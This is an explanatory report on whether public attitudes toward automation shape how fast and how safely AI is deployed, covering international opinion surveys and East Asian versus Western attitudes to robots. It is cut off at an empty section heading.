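# Do public attitudes toward automation shape how fast and how safely AI is deployed?

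## How could public attitudes change the way AI is deployed?

Automation is the use of technology to perform tasks with little or no human involvement. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of automation that handles tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as drafting a letter or driving a car. People disagree about how much of either they want, and governments and companies track these attitudes because they expect them to affect deployment. Public enthusiasm might speed up the adoption of a technology, and hostility might hold it back. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang argues that citizens should have a voice in AI policy because they have so much at stake. Zhang adds that studying their opinions could also help predict how they will act as voters and customers.

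The speed and safety of AI deployment are separate outcomes, although many people expect AI to be safer if critics slow it down. A technology can be dangerous or do little harm whether it arrives early or late, so evidence about its timing does not settle how much harm it does.

### The basic terms

Say a company wants to run driverless taxis in a town, and a resident tells a pollster that the taxis make her nervous. This is an attitude, meaning what a person says they think or feel about a technology, usually in answer to a survey question. Acceptance is willingness to use a technology, or to have it used on or around oneself. The resident accepts the taxis if she would ride in one or would not mind them on her street. Adoption is actual use, such as taking one of the taxis to work every Tuesday.

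Deployment means putting an AI system to work outside the laboratory, in anything from a small pilot to a service open to everyone. The company deploys its taxis when they pick up their first passengers. Resistance is action that makes deployment harder or more expensive. The resident and her neighbours are resisting if they fill the council chamber to oppose the taxi permit, but complaining at home does not count as resistance.

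Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that the literature often treats perception, attitude, acceptance and trust as interchangeable. Acceptance can also mean more than one thing, since *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) describes people who were more willing to let others have such agents than to adopt one themselves. The word "AI" is vague too, and a person who says they are against it may mean a chatbot, a police camera or the company that sells them. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), this vagueness contributes to public alarm and draws attention away from particular harms.

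Adoption can come long after deployment. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that a company can release a product to everyone overnight, but people still need time to change their habits around it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wider social process by which adoption rises "diffusion".

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems before or without releasing them, happens out of public sight. For example, a company's engineers might spend months writing software with a new model that no customer can buy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that these internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the public ones and more access to the company's code and computers.

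### Three links from attitude to harm

Public unease can make AI safer only if it leads people to act, their action delays or changes a deployment, and that delay or change reduces harm.

People often use a technology they dislike because an employer requires it or all their friends are on it, and they may not use one they like. In research by the economist Anders Humlum, telling workers what experts thought of ChatGPT changed their beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they used it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring behaviour from opinion, because people may support a use of AI without intending to use it, or oppose it without ever letting that affect their vote. The 189 surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed provide little evidence about behaviour, since 88% of the questions concerned what people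 know or believe and 7% concerned what they do.

Public attitudes can also matter when the public doesn't act on them. A company that expects an outcry may postpone a launch, and a minister who expects one may draft a rule early. This is probably common, but it is hard to measure because the outcry never happens. A company may also blame the public for a delay that had other causes.

When people act on their attitudes, deployment may still go ahead unchanged. A boycott doesn't reduce sales if the people boycotting were never going to buy. If a town turns away a data centre, which houses the computers that AI runs on, the developer may build it in the next county instead. Resistance can even speed up automation, because an employer who fears a strike has a reason to automate sooner.

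Changing how AI is deployed does not necessarily reduce harm. Suppose self-driving taxis arrive two years late. Fewer people get hurt if engineers use that time to fix faults that passengers would otherwise have discovered on the road, but if they work on something else, the taxis arrive with the same faults. And if the taxis would have crashed less often than the human drivers they replace, more people die during the delay.

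All three links in this chain must hold for public unease to reduce harm. As a hypothetical example, if each link held half the time, independently of the others, unease would reduce harm in only one case out of eight. A survey showing that most people are worried is evidence that the unease exists, but it doesn't establish any of the three links.

Enthusiasm works through the same links in the opposite direction. People who like a technology may adopt it early, so it comes into wide use sooner and there is less time to find its flaws first.

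### Who can act, and on what

Consumers can make a product fail by not buying it, if it depends on millions of individual purchases. But they can't refuse AI that someone else chooses, such as the software an insurer uses to price their policy. A boycott also needs many participants. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that a loud minority organises the boycotts and open letters against AI while most people quietly adopt it. However, the polls it cites in support mostly measure how people feel about AI, which is weak evidence of what they do.

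Workers can decline to use a system, strike, or bargain over terms, such as a rule that a nurse must check every dose an AI recommends. Their power depends on how hard they are to replace. It also tends to be limited to the firm or industry that signed the agreement, so a new competitor without a union can automate from its first day. Staff at AI companies are unusual because they can see internal deployment and object to it or tell outsiders about it.

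Local residents can influence how companies use land, water, power lines and streets, because companies need permits to use them. Residents can keep a building or a fleet of vehicles out of a particular place, and they sometimes win a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building or using something. But they have no say over which models run on computers in the next county.

Voters can influence AI deployment most widely, because a law can bind every company in a country and cover conduct that customers never see. But parties take positions on many issues, so voters' influence depends heavily on salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. A large majority may want strict rules for AI and still choose a party based on food prices. Politicians also can't infer much about people's views on regulating AI from their views on using it. *What governs attitudes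 towards AI* found that the benefits people see in AI shape their attitudes to its use but not to its governance, so someone may happily use a chatbot and still vote to restrict it.

Courts can order a company to stop a practice, award damages large enough to make it unprofitable, or compel the company to hand over internal documents. But they can act only when somebody brings a claim that the law recognises. Unease about the future rarely qualifies, so courts mostly act after something has gone wrong.

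Investors fund development before any product exists, so by withholding money they can affect a system the public has never heard of. But most of them base their decisions on expected profit, so public hostility influences them when it seems likely to cause lost sales, lawsuits or new rules. If one fund pulls out, another may see a chance to invest at a lower price.

Most of these groups have little influence over AI that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems do not draw the user complaints, press coverage and outside testing that released products do. AI laws do not reliably fill this gap. Kwon and Casper find both American and European rules unclear about internal use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law applies to such use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in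 *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best systems for themselves. If companies do keep them, consumers will not be able to influence how those systems are used by refusing to buy them.

### The testing window

The argument that slowing AI makes it safer rests on a stretch of time, the testing window. It is the time between a capability first existing and its wide use, in which people can test it, regulate it and bring it under oversight:

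*testing window = date of wide use − date the capability first exists*

A capability that first exists in one March and comes into wide use the next has a window of twelve months.

Resistance lengthens the window between a capability's arrival and its wide use when it delays only the wide use. But resistance may also delay the capability itself, if investors withdraw or residents block the data centres that developers need to train new models. If both come a year later, the window stays the same length. The world then has an extra year to prepare in general, but testers don't get the extra time they need with the actual system.

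Outsiders also may not know when the window opened. Stix and colleagues observe that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. If a company tells nobody for the first eight months of a twelve-month window, regulators and independent researchers have only four months left. Earlier disclosure would give them more time without delaying anything.

The closest published idea is the "adaptation buffer", Helen Toner's term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the period after the leading models gain a dangerous ability and before anyone who wants it can get it cheaply. Toner sees two ways to lengthen this period, which are to delay the ability's spread for a limited time and to forecast the ability better so that preparation starts sooner. The protection comes from work done during the period, such as repairing power companies' computer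 systems or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner limits the argument to misuse by bad actors and is much less hopeful that it would help against AI systems that escape human control. The testing window has the same limitation, because delaying a system's public release does not prevent harm it does earlier inside its developer's own network.

A longer window before release should ease the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof leave people exposed. How much the extra time helps depends on what can be learned before release. The same report warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the world. Some faults appear only when real people use the system, so a year of small, closely watched pilots may reveal more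 than a year in which nobody is allowed to use it.

### Gaining time and gaining conditions

Public resistance can delay a deployment, or it can attach safety requirements to it. Suppose a town votes for a two-year moratorium on self-driving taxis and then lets it lapse, and the company spends those two years improving its payment app. The taxis arrive two years later with no new safety requirements. A neighboring town could get safety requirements without a delay by letting the taxis start on the planned date but requiring a safety operator in every car for the first year and a report on every crash.

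Conditions on deployment often take time to meet, which makes it hard to tell whether the conditions or the delay improved safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety requirements already slow deployment in fields such as medicine, where regulators want evidence before a device reaches patients. Someone who saw slow deployment and good safety together in such a field might conclude that the delay made the devices safe. But the testing may account for all of the safety, and the delay may only be a side effect of the testing.

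Safety can also improve without delaying AI deployment or placing conditions on it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attempts to change which AI systems exist and how they spread from attempts to reduce the harm from a given level of spread. Training bank staff to recognise faked voices is an example of the second kind, and it makes customers safer however fast voice-faking software spreads.

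### Why a correlation proves little

Comparing countries' attitudes toward AI with their use of it cannot by itself show whether attitudes affect deployment, because use may also shape attitudes. *In-class AI usage and university students' attitudes* draws on self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A student who notices that she uses AI in every class may conclude that she approves of it. Safety can also improve attitudes. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said they had more trust in driverless taxis that had gone through step-by-step testing, so public trust in the taxis may be a result of careful deployment rather than its cause. But use does not always make people like a technology more. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a small group reported growing dependence on AI over more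 than a year while their feelings about it, good and bad, faded.

Wealth is another possible common cause of attitudes and AI use. Rich countries have fast internet and many office jobs that suit chatbots, which raises use whatever people think of AI. Wealth may also change what people think, for instance by giving them more to lose. A common cause like this can create a correlation between attitudes and use even when neither affects the other, and it can also hide a real effect.

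National averages bring a different problem, because people within a country disagree with one another. The between-country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, measures how much of the disagreement follows borders:

*between-country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)*

If only a tenth of the variation in opinion lies between countries, the rest lies among people in the same country, and nationality is a poor predictor of a person's opinion. Country averages can also mislead about individuals. Suppose that in each of two countries, people who like AI more also use it more, but the country where AI is better liked on average has poor internet access, so its people use AI less overall. Comparing the two averages would wrongly suggest that people who like AI more use it less.

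Surveying the public with the same questions every year could help show whether attitudes or AI use changed first. Dreksler and colleagues found few such surveys, and when they published in January 2025, they knew of none that tracked attitudes to AI in the United States.

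## What do people in different countries think of AI?

Many people feel both hopeful and worried about AI. When pollsters offer a mixed answer, it is the most popular choice in most countries, and people who lean one way are more often worried than enthusiastic. When pollsters ask about hope and worry separately, more than half of respondents may report each. Results differ a lot between countries, partly because pollsters recruit people and word questions differently.

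### Pew's surveys of 25 and 37 countries

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, so Greece counts as much as India, regardless of population.

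Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, and 5,023 Americans in June. It interviewed people by phone in 13 richer countries and face to face in 10 mostly poorer ones. In Australia and the United States, it used standing panels of people recruited at random.

About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. The mixed answer was the most common in 15 of the 25 countries, and excitement was not the most common in any. The table shows the results for eight of the countries, in per cent. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the three answers, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

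| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |

Attitudes toward AI can differ more within a country than between countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of Greeks under 35. This 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the most and least worried of the 25 countries, though Greece is an extreme case. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

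Pew repeated the question in 37 countries in 2026 and added one about jobs. Lippert (2026) presented the results in September in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, and 9% expected more. Another 13% expected little difference, and 25% were not sure. Nigerians were almost evenly divided, with 26% expecting fewer jobs and 27% more.

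Across the countries surveyed in 2026, a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. According to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey, concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it.

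### Surveys that ask about hope and worry separately

The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, published in June 2026. People could report both excitement and nervousness about products and services that use AI, without weighing one against the other. Almost as many said they were nervous as said they were excited, and often the same people said both.

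In the Asia-Pacific region, 64% of people were excited about AI and 52% were nervous (Ipsos, 2026). Those figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% must have felt both. Excitement was also more common than nervousness in Latin America (56% to 47%). Nervousness was more common in Europe (50% to 39%) and especially in North America (65% to 29%).

Pew puts people with mixed feelings in a single middle category, while Ipsos counts them as both excited and nervous. This probably explains much of why excitement looks so much more common in the Ipsos results. The public opinion chapter of Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual collection of AI statistics, draws on the previous Ipsos survey, so its agreement with Ipsos is not extra evidence.

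Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. They found that 68% of respondents felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried, so at least 29% felt both. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output.

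Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. People in advanced economies were almost evenly split: 38% thought the benefits were greater, 37% thought the risks were, and 25% thought the two were balanced. In emerging economies, half thought the benefits were greater. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on adopting AI, though a trust level below half does little to promote AI.

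GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. The countries were Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

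Brazil's place in that list is surprising, because Brazilians are among the most worried people in both of Pew's surveys. The difference in questions may explain this, since a person can expect AI to improve society without wanting more of it in daily life. The two pollsters may also have reached different kinds of Brazilians.

### How opinion has changed since 2021

Although Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that tracked American attitudes to AI, Pew has a series that comes close. It has asked Americans about excitement and concern every year since 2021. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

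| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Over the same years, the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Since then, concern has moved by no more than two points. Chance alone could produce a change of about that size, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

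The comparison with 2021 isn't exact, since Pew's first version of the question began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). But the change in wording probably doesn't explain the jump, because Ipsos asked different questions and also found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

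Young Americans' views of AI have changed the most. According to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of under-30s who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%. Pew Research Center found that in 2026, 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Among Americans aged 65 and over, the figure rose only from 58% to 63%. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults had become the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

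Adults aged 50 and over were more likely than younger adults to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. But АПН reports that young people account for the recent growth in concern, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

Changes in worldwide opinion are harder to measure. Pew's median for concern rose from 34% to 37% between its two surveys, but the second covered 12 more countries, which may account for the rise. In the four most worried countries of 2026, concern had risen by two to five points in a year. This is also weak evidence, because the highest results in a survey tend to include some that chance pushed up, and with a typical national sample of about 1,200 people, chance can move a result by several points.

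Ipsos finds little change in attitudes toward AI since 2023, although it subtitled its 2026 summary "The Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens". The share of people who think AI has more benefits than drawbacks fell between 2025 and 2026 in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both years. If the share were equally likely to rise or fall in each country, it would fall in at least 17 of them about one time in six, so this could easily be chance.

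Older polls can't extend these trends much further back. The World Risk Poll of 2019 covered 142 countries, and Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* found divided opinion. But they asked different questions and came before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

### How wording and answer options change the result

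Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 to see how much wording matters. All five used random samples and found more people negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap varied widely.

Pew found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in the middle. Quinnipiac University, which phoned 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. The negative shares are similar, but Quinnipiac's positive share is almost four times as large as Pew's.

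The polls probably differ because Pew offered a middle answer. Gallup's survey with Bentley University also offered one, and it found the same 9% positive as Pew. Only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave neither of the two main answers, so most people with mixed feelings must have picked a side. If both questions measured the same thing, nearly all of the people who would choose Pew's middle answer but picked a side for Quinnipiac must have picked the positive one. This comparison is rough, because feelings about AI are not the same as predictions about its effects, but it suggests that the people who tell Pew they are "equally" concerned and excited include many more mild supporters than mild critics.

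Pollsters can also ask how strongly people feel. When Ipsos surveyed 2,545 Americans for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Among people with these strong views, critics outnumber supporters by more than eight to one, while Quinnipiac's figures give a ratio of less than two to one.

The way a question begins can suggest an answer. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% said "very" and 35% said "somewhat". Roser's conclusion that 73% believe there is such a risk may be too strong, because "how concerned are you" implies that concern is normal, and "somewhat concerned" is easy to say to an interviewer.

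People report less worry about AI when they have to choose it over other problems. When Public First asked people in 15 countries what would worry them most over the coming five years, slightly more than one in three included AI, which still put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Quinnipiac polled only one country, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a ranking comes closer to measuring salience, because people have to leave something out.

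Pew varies whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first in its question, so that neither always benefits from its position, and keeps "equally concerned and excited" last. But the question is about the *increased* use of AI, so someone who is happy with the AI already on their phone but doesn't want it at their bank or doctor's surgery could truthfully answer that they are more concerned than excited.

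### Why surveys in the same month can have opposite headlines

On 17 September 2026, Pew published its finding that in 34 of 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them. Five days later, the polling company Gallup published a survey that also covered 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summed up Gallup's results as optimism outweighing concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

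These two results are compatible. A retired teacher may expect AI to eliminate many office jobs and still be glad that it helps her write letters. She would count as a pessimist on Pew's question about jobs but an optimist on Gallup's question about feelings.

However, Pew also asked about feelings, and there too it found the opposite of Gallup almost everywhere. Pew's middle answer could explain this. In its 2025 medians, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% in between. If everyone in the middle had to choose, positive answers would overtake negative ones once about 72% of them chose the positive side. The American comparison above suggests an even more lopsided split. The two surveys may also have reached different people, so the middle answer may not fully explain the difference.

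A writer can get opposite headlines from a single question. In Germany, 29% were mainly concerned, 53% felt both equally and 17% were mainly excited. A writer could accurately report either that 82% of Germans are at least as concerned as they are excited or that 70% are at least as excited as they are concerned, because both figures include the 53% who felt both equally.

Some headlines also overstate the results. According to TechSpot's headline, "most of the world" expects AI to shrink the job market, but Pew's median was 46%, and a quarter of people were unsure. The title *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes the same result more accurately.

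A count of countries doesn't show how close the results were in each one. Nigeria, where "more jobs" led by one point, counts as one country, and so does Australia, where 76% expected fewer jobs. The count also gives small and large populations equal weight, so "34 of 37 countries" doesn't show what share of the world's people hold a view.

### Who and what the surveys miss

Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Many international surveys of AI, including those by Ipsos and by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, still rely on online panels because visiting people at home in dozens of countries is slow and expensive.

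An online survey can reach nearly every kind of adult in Germany, but in Nigeria or India it misses much of the countryside and usually includes too many educated people from the cities. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, so online surveys probably exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries.

Differences in who was sampled may help explain why two studies found different attitudes in India. Gillespie and colleagues name India as one of six emerging economies with especially high trust in AI and positive attitudes towards it. But in Pew's face-to-face interviews, only 16% of Indians were mainly excited about AI, the same as the median for all 25 countries. The studies also asked different questions, which may also account for some of the difference.

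Gillespie and colleagues found that attitudes were still more positive in emerging economies after adjusting for age and education. This adjustment only partly corrects for the bias of surveying people online, because a young graduate who answers online surveys in Lagos may think differently from an equally young and educated person in a village with poor reception.

When many people don't answer a survey question, their country can look less concerned about AI than it is. In Pew's 2025 survey, 19% of Indians and 29% of Germans were mainly concerned, but 26% of Indians gave no answer, compared with 1% of Germans. Among people who did answer, 26% of Indians and 29% of Germans were mainly concerned, so most of the gap disappears. Nobody knows what the others would have said if they had formed an opinion.

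Gallup International, which is separate from Gallup, asked people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI would replace their own jobs. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that only 13% of Pakistani respondents were worried, but 52% were not in paid work and nearly 26% gave no answer. Of the 23% who gave an opinion, more than half were worried.

Some people give an opinion about AI when they know almost nothing about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 48% of Kenyans had heard at least a little about AI, yet 91% chose one of the survey's three feelings about it. So at least 43% expressed a feeling about something they had not reported hearing of. They may have been reacting to technology in general, or to the few words the interviewer had just read to them.

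Translation adds another uncertainty. The Spanish word *excitado* often means sexually aroused, so a translator has to render "excited" as something closer to "enthusiastic" or "hopeful". More people may call themselves hopeful than enthusiastic, so that choice alone could produce a difference of a few points between Mexico and Canada.

Most of these surveys also ask about "AI" as if it were one thing. The 3,488 Americans behind Pew's 52% figure in June 2026 also answered questions about AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that they were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. A hospital deciding whether to buy translation software would therefore learn very little from the 52%. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

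## Do East Asians accept robots and AI more than Westerners?

Researchers who gave the same tests to East Asians and Westerners have mostly found small differences in their attitudes toward robots. These differences don't always fit the common belief that East Asians, above all the Japanese, welcome robots while Westerners fear them. But a recent survey of 29 countries found people in Japan and South Korea more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery, so a narrower version of the belief may be right.

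### Why people expect East Asians to like robots

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest recent case that East Asians accept robots more than Westerners do. Its argument starts with religion. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits called *kami* live in seas, mountains and flowers, and more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Someone who grows up with the idea that a mountain can have a spirit may find it easy to believe that a robot has one too. Medieval Christians, by contrast, ranked everything in the universe, from rocks up through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. A talking machine has no obvious place in that ranking and may seem like a rival to humans.

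Buddhism may also affect how people see robots. Buddhists traditionally deny that people have a permanent soul, so not having one doesn't set machines apart from people. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) notes that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori thought robots could realise their Buddha-nature. It contrasts this with the ban on idols in Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which can make building a humanlike machine look like taking over God's role.

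Another explanation is that Japanese fiction tends to portray robots as heroes and Western fiction tends to portray them as threats, though both have exceptions. The best-known robot in Japanese comics, Astro Boy, fights crime and feels human emotions. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots revolt, and Western films such as *The Terminator* have repeated the theme. But Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a son and then rejects him, and MacDorman and colleagues see unease about such inventions in many Japanese stories. Hollywood has also made films with robot heroes.

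A study of 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden counts against the religious explanation that animism, the belief in spirits in things, makes individuals like AI. About 44% of the Japanese participants and 26% of the Swedish participants attributed life to natural phenomena such as fire or to artificial things such as houses, but these people did not have clearly better attitudes to AI than others in their country. Participants' impressions of AI in popular culture were not clearly related to their attitudes either. The participants were volunteers, many of them students or academics, so the study is weak evidence about the two nations.

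MacDorman and colleagues similarly report that Japanese robotics researchers they interviewed often cited Shinto animism as a reason for their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it. Shinto also can't explain attitudes in South Korea, where more than a quarter of the population identified as Christian in the 2015 census.

Yam and colleagues acknowledge that studies comparing East and West directly have mixed results. They also cite positive findings from several Asian countries. For example, South Korean doctors and medical students were mostly in favour of AI in healthcare, and workers in China thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a person did. Neither finding includes a Western comparison, and Western doctors may like medical AI just as much.

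### Who promoted Japan's robot culture

Historians and anthropologists challenge the stereotype differently, arguing that much of Japan's "robot culture" is recent and that people with an interest in selling robots helped to create it. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) draws on months of work in a Japanese robotics laboratory and interviews with 25 researchers to describe how government, companies and universities present robots as the natural continuation of Japanese tradition.

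*Karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (roughly 1600 to 1868) that could serve tea or shoot arrows, are often presented as ancestors of the modern robot. Šabanović points out that the dolls had become relatively obscure before they resurfaced in the 1960s, when they helped rebut the claim that Japan's technology depended on other countries' inventions. In the 1930s, popular Japanese images of robots showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Shinto is many centuries older than those images, so it can't by itself explain why Japanese portrayals of robots became friendly a few decades later.

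The 2005 World Expo in Aichi, Japan, displayed about a hundred robots and drew more than 22 million visitors. The robots cleaned, gave directions and looked after children, in line with the economy ministry's plan to make "partner robots" a major industry. Manufacturers also use tradition to promote robots. Each PARO, a robot seal for older people in care, comes with a birth certificate in the style of a Japanese family register.

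The Japanese government's Innovation 25 plan also promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology, according to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010). *The making of national robot history in Japan* (Kovacic, 2018) traces how companies and the government built a national history for robots by giving them "lineages". The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that robots tend to reflect the priorities of the state and the companies that pay for them, according to The Japan Society's review of her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*.

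Japanese people may sincerely like robots, because a promotional campaign can succeed. If it did, their attitude is partly a result of the policy, and a country that wanted the same attitude would need a similar campaign more than a particular religious tradition. Either way, exhibitions, mascots and government plans are poor evidence of what the public thinks.

### What questionnaires about robots found

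Most direct comparisons use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan. Respondents rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover interacting with robots (such as feeling nervous about operating one in front of other people), robots' influence on society (such as their effect on children), and robots that have emotions. Researchers reverse the scores for favourable statements, so a higher score means a more negative attitude.

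*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) gave the scale to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people, most of them university students. The Japanese were significantly more worried than the others about robots' influence on society. The groups were so small that the result could easily change in another sample, and all the Chinese participants lived in the Netherlands.

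A later, larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), surveyed 467 people of seven nationalities. About half were recruited through universities and the rest through online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The table gives each group's average scores, where higher numbers are more negative, and the share of the group that came from the Aibo communities.

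| Nationality | People | From Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| British | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japanese | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Dutch | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| German | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| Chinese | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexican | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

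Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype predicts. The Japanese had the most negative average attitude toward robots with emotions, although only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant, and barely so. But they were significantly more comfortable than the Germans about interacting with robots, so the study does not show that the Japanese dislike them. They were also more comfortable than the Chinese, which is evidence against a single East Asian attitude.

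These averages are hard to interpret because of how people joined the study. Members of the Aibo communities were more positive about robots than other participants, and they made up 63% of the Americans but 24% of the Mexicans. The statistical analysis accounted for membership, but the averages in the table are not adjusted for it. The published figures also contain an error. Bartneck and colleagues give interaction scores of 3.23 and 2.07 for the Japanese when split by membership, but their overall Japanese average is 1.75, which is lower than both group scores.

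Both of these studies suggest that the Japanese worry about robots because people who see many of them know their shortcomings. Yam and colleagues suggest the opposite, that exposure makes people in Asia more accepting. Either could be true, but because exposure can explain both results, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

A questionnaire may also miss what people would have said in their own words. To avoid this, *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, by Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, asked 335 people in Britain and Japan open questions about humanoid (human-shaped) robots. About 71% of the Japanese respondents said something negative about these robots becoming widespread, compared with 48% of the British. The Japanese were also more likely to mention harm to human relationships or society (38% against 13%).

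Yet the British objected more to robots doing "human" work. When Syrdal and colleagues asked which tasks robots should not do, 71% of the British answers concerned tasks such as caring, showing empathy and making decisions, compared with 41% of the Japanese answers. The Japanese more often ruled out crime and war. A British participant might therefore have felt positive about robots in general but objected to a robot nurse, so which group was more accepting depends on whether the question is about robots in general or particular tasks.

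### What reaction times add

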